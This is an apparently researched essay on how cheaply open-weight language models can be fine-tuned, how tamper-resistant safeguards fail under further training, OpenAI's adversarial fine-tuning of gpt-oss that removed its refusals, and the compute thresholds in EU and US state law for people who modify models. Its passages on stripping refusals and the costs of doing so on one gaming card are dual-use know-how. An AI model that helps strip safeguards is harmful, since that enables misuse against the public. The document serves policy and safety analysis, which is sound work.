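Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a program rewards the good ones, needs very little adapter capacity. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, so 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provide no more than 320,000 bits. In experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning on such problems.

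For the same reason, reinforcement learning is a poor way to add facts. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in the training data for a simple task. Supervised training, which shows the model the correct answers, stored 92% of the secret bits. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever produced a secret by chance and so almost never earned a reward for one.

Supervised training can add facts, up to a limit. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that an adapter of a given rank can hold only so much, and that raising the rank raises the limit. It also finds that small adapters are more efficient per parameter and suggests splitting knowledge among many of them. Tan and colleagues instead found that adapters stored more bits per parameter at higher ranks. But they used random data and trained for much longer than usual, so the advice to use many small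 adapters may still hold for ordinary documents.

New knowledge can also displace old knowledge. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes small models that learned to plan with a set of software tools without the tools' descriptions in the prompt. The tuned models planned better than a baseline that had the descriptions. But on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, Gemma 4 E4B kept only about 80% of its original score and Qwen3-4B 61%. Raising the rank to 32 improved planning but preserved less general knowledge than lower ranks did. When the set of descriptions is short, putting it in the prompt may be better because that leaves the weights unchanged.

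### Safeguards and the training they withstand

Developers train many chat models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes how a model behaves, but the model may still contain the information it refuses to give. Researchers have repeatedly found that cheap fine-tuning weakens such safeguards, according to the review *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. One method, RepNoise, trains the model to turn its internal representation of harmful questions into noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of such questions after an attacker had trained it on up to 10,000 examples. If those examples averaged 512 tokens, 10,000 of them would equal the standard job, which takes an hour or two on a gaming card with a 7B model. Another method, TAR, tries to remove dangerous knowledge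 and make it hard to restore. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) claims that TAR resisted 5,000 training steps and was the first method to hold up under its developers' tests.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests of both methods with small changes and got very different results. For RepNoise, shuffling the training examples was enough to change the result. The original test used a fixed order, so repeating it unchanged could not have revealed the weakness.

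Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still raise an attacker's costs. They want developers to state exactly which attacks a defence has withstood, and compare this to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies 15 minutes of resistance to an expert with common tools. A model's defence could similarly be rated by the training budget it withstands, provided the tests within that budget are varied enough.

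To keep knowledge of biological threats out of a model from the start, O'Brien and colleagues removed related documents from the pretraining data. They then trained 6.9B-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged potentially relevant documents with a keyword list, and in one version they then ran some of those documents through a small classifier. The stricter version removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and caused no visible loss in unrelated abilities.

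The team then tried to restore the knowledge with two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs. Each run made two passes over scientific text on the filtered subjects, 305 million tokens in all, and took about 17 hours on two H200s. The team also reports 10,000 steps per run, but at 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step that would be 328 million tokens, so the step count is probably rounded. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. Circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining, was much less resistant and quickly failed even when the team trained the model on harmless Wikipedia text.

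A gaming card can train on the same 305 million tokens in less than a week. Wu and colleagues report 951 tokens per second for full fine-tuning of a 7B model on one RTX 3090, with 61.5 GB of host memory. At that speed, the training takes 3.7 days. On an RTX 4090, at the 4,300 tokens per second that Schultheis and Alistarh measured, it takes about 20 hours. The result is far stronger than earlier ones, but someone with one card could train on many more tokens, and the experiments don't show what would happen then.

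The filtered models could still answer questions about the missing subjects when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and added passages used together. The evaluation used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and these don't measure whether a model could help with a real project. Filtering can't protect refusals in subjects where the knowledge has to stay in the model, or models that have already been released.

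Few developers say whether they use data filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examines the documentation of open-weight models and finds a paragraph or more on data filtering for only three language models: gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4. Some of those passages are about later stages of training. OpenAI also studied what a determined attacker could achieve by fine-tuning gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

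### What one gaming card can change

The table shows how long one RTX 3090 would take to make each kind of change to a 7B model, based on token counts from published runs and the 951 tokens per second that Wu and colleagues report.

| Change | Published run | Tokens processed | One RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Guanaco, about three passes over 9,846 examples | up to 15.4 million | 4.5 hours |
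| Narrow skill | mathematics questions, two passes | 206 million | 2.5 days |
| Narrow skill | programming questions, four passes | 292 million | 3.6 days |
| Knowledge of a subject | Python code | 20 billion | 243 days |
| General capability | pretraining of one *Deep Ignorance* model | 550 billion | 18 years |

Anyone with the minimum hardware and suitable examples can change how a model behaves, including any safeguards that depend only on behaviour, because training usually takes less than a week. A card that can train a 7B model at all will usually finish by the next day. For a 70B model on two gaming cards, the estimates based on the Llama 3 tutorial put a run of Guanaco's length at one to five days.

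Training a model in a narrow skill takes a few days per attempt, so the number of attempts matters. A search through 165 combinations of settings, as in *ALTO*, would occupy the card for more than a year if each attempt took 2.5 days. The choice of data matters too. Llama 2 7B scored 49.7% on HumanEval after eight passes over the programming questions, about 580 million tokens, but 26.3% after 20 billion tokens of Python code. The questions resembled the test much more closely than the Python code did, so the comparison is weak evidence about programming in general, but it is relevant to someone who has one particular task in mind and can train on data that resembles it.

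A low hardware minimum can be misleading when the goal is to teach a model a large amount of new knowledge. Quantization and offloading make the model fit, but they don't reduce the number of tokens it has to process, and LoRA saves at most a third of the arithmetic. Renting hardware is the practical option. At the best speed that Obozov and colleagues measured for an 8B model on an H100, 20 billion tokens take about 690 card-hours, or roughly $2,700 at an illustrative $4 an hour. Small companies and some individuals can afford that, but they also need enough text to train on.

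A gaming card is too slow to give a model general capability. It would need the 18 years shown in the table to produce a model that O'Brien and colleagues never meant to compete with the best of its size. Someone who wants a more capable model does better to download a newer one and fine-tune it.

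## Release decisions that depend on the cost of modification

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep and share them even if hosting sites delete their copies. The developer also can't see how people use the model or cut off someone who misuses it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists these among the main differences between open-weight models and models that stay on a company's servers. The developer therefore has to judge the risks before release, including those from versions that other people will make later.

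### The argument from cost

One argument for releasing a model relies on how much it costs to change it:

1. The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, which limits misuse of the released version.
2. Removing the refusals, or teaching the model a dangerous skill, takes hardware, money, data and expertise.
3. Few people who want to cause serious harm can afford this.
4. Releasing the weights therefore adds little risk.

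A developer implicitly relies on the argument when it estimates the risk of an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss model, cites the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. It objects that such tests cover only the released version.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the list: that every attacker has to pay the cost separately, and that the cost stays high for as long as people have the weights.

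Safeguards limit what people can do with an unmodified model. On OpenAI's questions about creating biological threats, the safety-trained gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. But *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) cites a study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets made models less safe, so some modified versions will have weaker safeguards even if nobody sets out to remove them.

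Deliberately removing refusals costs very little. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the cost of the original training, and a change in behaviour can cost far less than that. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 family would cost about $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices. One per cent of that is $60,000, while the standard job on a 70B model costs roughly $10 to $31 on a rented A100.

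Adding a dangerous skill can cost much more, because it may take far more training and specialised data. Even then, the computing may cost less than finding the data.

Almost everyone who wants to cause serious harm can afford the few dollars it takes to remove a model's refusals. They may well lack data, technical knowledge, laboratory equipment or materials, so the argument has to rely on those barriers.

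Attackers don't each have to pay for the modification either, because one person can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for everyone else to download. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, warns that such copies limit the value of a developer's safeguards. OpenAI's study lists several publicly available "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek R1 and of smaller models derived from it.

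### How cheaper fine-tuning could raise hazards

*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) argues that research on cheaper fine-tuning makes open-weight models more dangerous. The paper treats risk as the product of hazard (how severe and common the sources of harm are), exposure (how much contact people have with them) and vulnerability (how badly people suffer as a result), but its argument covers only hazard.

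Chan and colleagues' main example is a small group that wants to carry out a chemical attack. The group will go ahead if its members think the benefit is greater than the cost. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change the benefit, but it may lower the cost, because a suitably tuned model could guide the group through the work. Even help with minor gaps in knowledge could matter. Chan and colleagues cite the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, some of whose attacks failed because of small omissions in method.

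Cheaper fine-tuning could also help governments deter such groups, but Chan and colleagues doubt that this effect is large. Governments often fail to identify attackers because they have no sensors in the right places, which a better model doesn't fix. Borders and jurisdiction limit punishment more than computing does. Governments can also afford to build models without any savings on fine-tuning. On balance, the cost of an attack falls and a few more groups find it worthwhile. The argument applies mainly to later models, since those of 2023 didn't seem useful for chemical attacks.

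Computing costs have fallen since 2023, which has made part of this argument less important. Halving the price of a $4 training run saves an attacker $2, which won't affect anyone's decision to carry out a chemical attack. Further savings matter more if the attacker needs to train on billions of tokens or use long reinforcement learning runs.

Chan and colleagues recognise that expertise may be a greater obstacle than computing. They expect tutorials and ready-made software to handle the programming, but they are unsure whether attackers could find data that adds new capabilities. One advantage of a model over a human adviser is that a group looking for experts risks attracting police attention.

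They also worry that many people could share the cost of a large project. Volunteers could train one model together over the internet. In one experiment they cite, such training took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as training in a data centre, although the network was 100 times slower. People could also combine models that were tuned separately, for example one for a language and one for a task. Both methods could produce more models than anyone can test for safety, some of them from anonymous developers.

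Chan and colleagues call combining expert models at large scale highly speculative. Aharon and colleagues tested combinations of public adapters and found almost no benefit, which gives little reason to expect large-scale combination soon.

Their proposals are all technical:

- Developers could make a model as hard to fine-tune for a chosen harmful task as a model that has had no training at all. An early experiment by Henderson and colleagues suggests that this may be possible.
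- They could remove dangerous information from the model, or leave it out of the training data.
- Researchers could look for safeguards that survive fine-tuning in general.

Developers can use any of these methods and still release their weights. In later tests, leaving information out of the training data held up better than methods meant to make harmful fine-tuning harder.

Chan and colleagues calculate that withholding a model's weights could delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by years, even if cheaper training from scratch eventually spreads them anyway. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and the cost of reaching the same level halves every nine months, a rate that other researchers measured for computer vision, it would take about 12 years for the cost to fall to $1,000. If the developer published the weights, people could have the model immediately for the cost of a download.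 Society could use the delay to develop broad-spectrum antiviral drugs or stronger liability rules.

### Marginal risk, benefits and missing capability

Kapoor and colleagues ask how much risk open-weight models add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and older software. They call this the marginal risk. To assess it, a researcher should:

1. name the threat and the likely attackers;
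2. describe the risk that exists without open-weight models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. present evidence of added risk;
5. consider how easily new defences could reduce it;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They say that the six studies don't by themselves show an increase in risk, but they don't claim that the studies are wrong.

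Their assessments differ greatly between threats. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open-weight model. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't greatly change the balance, so the judgement would need to be reassessed for later models.

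Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Cheap modification is a central part of this harm, because people can fine-tune an image generator to depict a particular person and then share the tuned model with others, who need no expertise to use it. Many such generators run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to stop the general models from spreading, but they support action against distributing versions made for this purpose.

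Under the marginal-risk framework, the argument of Chan and colleagues is incomplete, because they give reasons to expect more attacks but don't measure how many more. For biological threats, Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which people using a language model didn't have significantly better access to the necessary information than people using the internet alone. Both studies are from 2024 and tested the models of that time.

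Considering only marginal risk can miss a large increase in risk that builds up through small steps. If each new open-weight model scored four points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, five releases would raise the score by 20 points, although no single release would look like a major change. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* therefore recommends considering absolute risk as well.

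A second reply to Chan and colleagues is that cheap fine-tuning has benefits, several of which they describe. Academics without large budgets can study how models work, and volunteers can adapt a model to a language that no company would find profitable. Civil society groups can build their own tools, for example to check facts in the media, without depending on a few rich firms. Kapoor and colleagues add that firms can tune a model on confidential data without sending it to anyone. They also note limits, for instance that weights alone don't reveal what is in the training data and that open models do little to reduce concentration among chip makers.

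A defence that made all fine-tuning expensive would remove these benefits along with the hazards, which is a reason to prefer defences that block only particular tasks, if any prove reliable. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't include a way to weigh benefits against risks, so it can't settle a release decision by itself.

A third reply is that attackers are limited mainly by what models can do, and much less by the cost of modifying them. Removing a model's refusals won't give it abilities it lacks, and if it is already able to help with an attack, a few dollars are enough to bring that ability out. NTIA points out that even with a capable model, someone still has to physically produce the pathogen or chemical, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. Chan and colleagues cite an argument that testing whether a biological agent can spread is far harder than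 making it.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can test this third reply by spending a lot of money on modifying a model and seeing how much more dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to its "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help with creating known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models in general.

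OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who couldn't train such a model from scratch but understood machine learning, had good software and equipment for reinforcement learning, could collect specialised data, and could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on GPU time. At Thinking Machines' autumn 2026 price for the same model, $1 million would pay for about 265,000 standard jobs.

Extra reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests first cut its refusal rate to nearly zero. With slightly adjusted settings, the model kept its performance on general tests.

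For biology, the researchers also trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while answering. The training data included public biology datasets and internal ones, some of which took more expertise to build than a novice has. Because early versions of the model did worst at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the researchers had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

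The researchers compared the tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, since OpenAI had rated o3 below High. On their own biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one test and lower on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

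The researchers didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. On most tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss without browsing.

The cybersecurity training had almost no effect. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a system to find hidden text. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

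Other methods, such as training on successful solutions from a stronger model, added at most four percentage points. The model usually failed because it used tools badly, wasted time on slow commands or abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with cybersecurity. The researchers estimated that it would solve 75% of the professional challenges if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker might make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

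OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the tuned model didn't reach High in either area, and the study contributed to the decision to release the original model. Because the tuned model already refused almost no requests, the conclusion doesn't depend on modification being expensive.

The study also supports the view that capability is the main obstacle. It attributes most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and using a browser. Removing refusals is cheap, and gpt-oss could use a browser before the extra training, so the rest of the assumed budget seems to have added relatively little.

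This may not hold for other models. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, so there was less left to gain than with a model that had received little. The researchers also say they may have underestimated an attacker, because their datasets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't retrain the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

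They did find indirect evidence on that last point. Although gpt-oss had seen about half as much biology text as OpenAI's o4-mini, it did about as well on biology tests. They infer that adding more biology text might not bring quick gains. But halving some datasets is much milder than the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, so the result provides little evidence about adding knowledge that a model never had.

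The study doesn't show how far the tuned gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High threshold in biology, so the safety margin is unclear. The model was about level with o3, which was also below the threshold. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss.

### What Meta and NTIA assume about modification

A release decision that relies on modification being expensive becomes wrong when the cost falls. A developer can avoid this by assuming that people will modify the model. The decision is then wrong only if they can make the model more dangerous than it appeared in the developer's tests. Meta's rules once barely addressed modification, but have moved towards this approach.

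Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the company's first risk framework, presented openness as an advantage because outside researchers can assess the models independently. In version 1.1 of the framework, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The company would stop development if a model reached the critical level and it couldn't reduce the risk.

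*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the framework's examples of how to reduce risk unpromising. These include fine-tuning, filters against misuse, sanctions screening, blocking users by location, and staged release. Most of these are of little use once people have the weights, because they can run the model without the filters, share it across borders, and train away the developer's fine-tuning.

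In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier document, Meta now considers skilled and motivated attackers who continue training an open-weight model. If Meta is thinking of publishing a model's weights, it will train the model in dangerous subjects itself to estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta also promises to publish a report for each open release with the test results and the reasons for the decision.

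Meta also lowered the threshold for high risk, which now covers any model whose deployment could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Meta will deploy such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In the framework's example for biology, safeguards should make the model refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks.

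An open-weight model could hardly meet the second condition if the attacks included fine-tuning, since OpenAI's training reduced refusals to almost nothing. Read strictly, the framework would prevent Meta from publishing the weights of a high-risk model unless it finds safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

Another passage can be read more loosely. In it, Meta says it "may take into account monetary costs" and other obstacles to misuse, including access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories, but it does not specify an attacker's budget. Materials and laboratories are real obstacles for an attacker. Computing is a weak obstacle to removing refusals, and if Meta gave it much weight, the release decision would again depend on modification being expensive.

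NTIA's 2024 report, which President Biden ordered in October 2023, was his administration's main study of the question. NTIA (2024) accepted that fine-tuning takes far fewer resources than training a new model, and expected the gap to widen. It also accepted that people can remove safeguards, but recommended that the government monitor the risks and not restrict the models then available.

NTIA bases its reasoning on marginal risk, and counts a risk only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed weights. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models. It must also come from future releases and go beyond what people can already do with published weights. NTIA adds that the existence of one unsafe open model doesn't make it wise to release another.

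The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found the evidence too weak either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government track how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones, because the abilities of closed models indicate what open ones will soon be able to do. NTIA acknowledged that evidence of danger may emerge only after developers have released a model, when it is too late to restrict it.

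NTIA also suggests that legal measures such as takedown requests may work better for large models, because people tend to run these in commercial data centres. That advantage shrinks when cheaper hardware lets someone modify a 70B model on a desktop. The report leaves out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although these are the easiest to train on a gaming card. NTIA notes this limitation and adds that newer small models can match older large ones.

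### Setting the attacker's budget

Someone will probably remove a model's refusals soon after release and share the modified model. The developer should therefore judge the model as if it had no refusals, and doesn't need to calculate the cost of removing them.

A budget matters for dangerous skills that take more training. Suppose a developer is about to release a 70B model and is worried about groups that can spend $10,000 on computing. Testing the model with $10,000 of training would show what such a group can do on the day of release. But if the cost of computing halves every h months, then after t months the same money buys as much training as

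B · 2^(t/h)

buys at release, where B is the group's budget.

The table uses two values for h, nine months and two years. The nine-month value comes from the calculation by Chan and colleagues. The two-year value roughly matches the fall in the rental cost of the Alpaca run, from just under $100 in March 2023 to $31 in July 2026. The nine-month value includes improvements in training methods, while the two-year value reflects only cheaper rental.

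| Time after release | Test budget if costs halve every 9 months | Test budget if costs halve every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 year | $25,000 | $14,000 |
| 3 years | $160,000 | $28,000 |
| 5 years | $1,020,000 | $57,000 |

OpenAI assumed a modification budget of at least $1 million. If costs fall at the faster rate, a group with $10,000 could not afford the same work for about five years. The assumption doesn't account for what a government or a large company could spend, but these could also train their own model or buy help elsewhere.

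The developer can also use a test result to estimate when a group could afford to make the model dangerous. If that takes $100,000 of training, a group with $10,000 will be able to afford it after two and a half years at the faster rate, or after more than six and a half years at the slower one. Neither rate is certain, and computing prices sometimes rise, as Thinking Machines' did in July 2026.

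Choosing the period to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. A developer who cares only about marginal risk can stop counting when another open-weight model of equal ability appears, perhaps after a year or two. But every developer could reason this way and rely on the next release to make its own unimportant. A developer concerned with absolute risk needs a longer period, ideally one that lasts until society has defences against the threat.

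The budget should cover training, including failed attempts, rather than the purchase of a machine. The 16 A100s needed for full fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B in early 2023 cost about $240,000 to buy, but an attacker could have rented them. At the speed of Meta's OPT-175B run, adjusted for the smaller model, they would have finished the standard job in about half an hour, for roughly $40 in rent.

The minimum hardware for fine-tuning a model can fall suddenly, even after its weights are public. Wu and colleagues reported full fine-tuning of Qwen3.6-27B on one RTX 3090 after the model's release. The developer can't predict from a smooth halving rate when such a method will appear, so it should assume from the beginning that an attacker will have enough memory.

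After a model's release, attackers will also get better training data and better software for letting it use tools, which a bigger test budget doesn't account for. OpenAI's researchers expected that more elaborate tools could have raised their results. A model that stays just below the danger level in the developer's tests is therefore a poor candidate for release, even if the test budget was generous.

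In a staged release, the developer gives the weights to selected researchers first, which allows time to learn more before making them public. This approach fails if anyone passes the weights on, which Meta couldn't prevent with LLaMA in early 2023.

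## Legal thresholds for people who modify models

A law that puts duties on AI developers has to define who counts as the developer after someone else modifies the model. The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If every fine-tuned copy counted as a new model, a small company that spent $2 on an adapter and sold the result could have the same duties as the firm that trained the original. But if no copy counted, a large company could train someone else's model for years and sell it under its own name without taking on any of these duties.

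Lawmakers have mostly drawn the line by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. For most language models it is roughly

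C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The Commission admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and may replace it later.

### The European one-third rule

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The AI Act doesn't specify when this happens. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Systemic risks are those specific to the most advanced models, and the Act presumes them for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

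If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The lower threshold is based on 10²³ because the Commission uses that number as its test for a general-purpose model.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. Full fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, P, so P cancels out of the formula. The modifier therefore has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Two small models in the guidelines' annex were each trained on 36 trillion tokens, so someone modifying either one would reach the threshold at 12 trillion tokens, or about 2.3 million standard jobs.

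The methods that reduced hardware requirements hardly affect this count of operations. Developers don't have to include operations spent recomputing activations, and an operation counts the same at any numerical precision. Offloading doesn't change the count, and LoRA reduces it by at most a third. A modifier who switches from a cluster to one gaming card therefore stays in almost the same legal position.

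A modifier who crosses the threshold must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary, but only for the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the original developer can't cross the threshold by fine-tuning its own model, because the Commission treats all of that developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

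When a customer trains a model on a hosted service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the original provider is the modifier. The Commission would decide case by case and considers control over the weights an important factor.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would also have counted as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the computing cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices.

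Legislators changed this threshold several times. An earlier version set it at a quarter of the original model's training compute and required developers who gave others the means to fine-tune to provide enough information for them to work out whether they had reached it. The blogger thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* summarizes this duty as telling people the original compute figure so they could divide it by four. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a later version with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations but without the $10 million condition.

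The dollar condition would have made little difference at first. The Commission's annex assumes that an H100 reaches about 495 trillion operations per second in practice. At that speed, 3 × 10²⁵ operations take nearly 17 million card-hours, which cost $67 million at $4 an hour. The price would have to fall below about 60 cents an hour before a run could pass the compute threshold and still cost less than $10 million. If prices kept falling after that, a fixed dollar amount would exempt larger and larger runs.

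Under the bill, a modifier below the threshold had no duties as a developer. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any "covered model derivative" posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It could not release a model if that risk was unreasonable, and it could not use a contract to shift its liability under the bill to users.

However, the bill's definition of a derivative included unmodified copies but included copies fine-tuned below the compute threshold only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $20 was not a derivative. This gap was probably a drafting mistake, because the bill also required developers to test for risks from later modifications, explicitly including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

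### The state laws now in force or on the way

SB 53, California's replacement for SB 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

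The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and any later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. On the natural reading, someone who adds a small amount of training to a frontier model does not become a frontier developer, although the modified model is still a frontier model.

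This wording could leave a model without any responsible developer. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds the limit of 10²⁶, but neither company has reached it alone.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered some models made by "knowledge distillation", a cheaper way to produce a capable model by training it to imitate a stronger one. Under the bill that the National Law Review describes, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, omits this rule and the original $100 million condition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It uses California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word.

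Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the compute definition is again the same.

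An amendment published by the Illinois General Assembly during drafting would have clarified that the original trainer is not the frontier developer of a version that an unaffiliated person creates. The modifier would be, but only if they met the definition themselves for that version. The definition in the engrossed bill, *SB0315*, omits these sentences, so under that wording, who counts as the frontier developer of a modified version is left to interpretation.

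### How far a small run is from the thresholds

The 27B run by Wu and colleagues trained every weight on one H800 and was long for a single card. It processed at most 283 million tokens in about 58 hours, over 3,841 steps of 72 examples each. At 220 trillion operations per second, the run used about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The Commission's formula gives the same result for 27 billion parameters.

The table compares this run with the legal thresholds. The third row assumes that the original developer trained the 27B model on 36 trillion tokens, the same number as for the two models in the annex. The cost assumes $4 per card-hour and the speed of the H800 run.

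| Run or threshold | Operations | Number of such 27B runs | Time on one H800 | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 27B run | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 | 58 hours | $230 |
| EU fallback, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 730 | 4.8 years | $170,000 |
| EU one-third rule, 36 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 42,000 | 280 years | $10 million |
| EU fallback, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 73,000 | 480 years | $17 million |
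| SB 1047, fine-tuning | 3 × 10²⁵ | 660,000 | 4,300 years | $150 million |
| SB 53, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | 2.2 million | 14,400 years | $500 million |

An original developer that keeps its training data secret can make modifiers subject to the law after using much less compute. With 36 trillion training tokens, the 27B model would be below the systemic-risk limit, so a modifier who couldn't estimate its training compute would have to use the lower fallback, which is 58 times lower than a third of the actual training compute.

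Even an expensive attack could stay below most of these thresholds. At the same price and speed, $1 million, the low end of the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed in its gpt-oss study, buys about 2 × 10²³ operations. That exceeds the lower European fallback but is only about a seventeenth of the higher one and less than 1% of SB 1047's threshold.

### Do the rules miss what matters?

The Commission intends its threshold to be well above ordinary fine-tuning. Its *General FAQ* explains that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork. According to the guidelines, few modifications may reach the threshold today, and its main purpose is to prepare for larger modifications in the future.

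There are good reasons for this. Most of the modified models on Hugging Face are probably harmless, and legal advice would cost many of their makers far more than the training did. Authorities could hardly check hundreds of thousands of uploads. People who secretly modify a model to misuse it wouldn't register anyway, and under the AI Act they normally wouldn't be providers, since a provider has to supply the model as part of a commercial activity.

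Lowering the European threshold would also achieve less than it seems. A modifier who exceeds it does not have to test whether the model is dangerous, provided the model is one without systemic risk. If the modifier also releases the model under a free and open-source licence and meets the other conditions, the only remaining duties are to have a copyright policy and to provide a summary of the training data.

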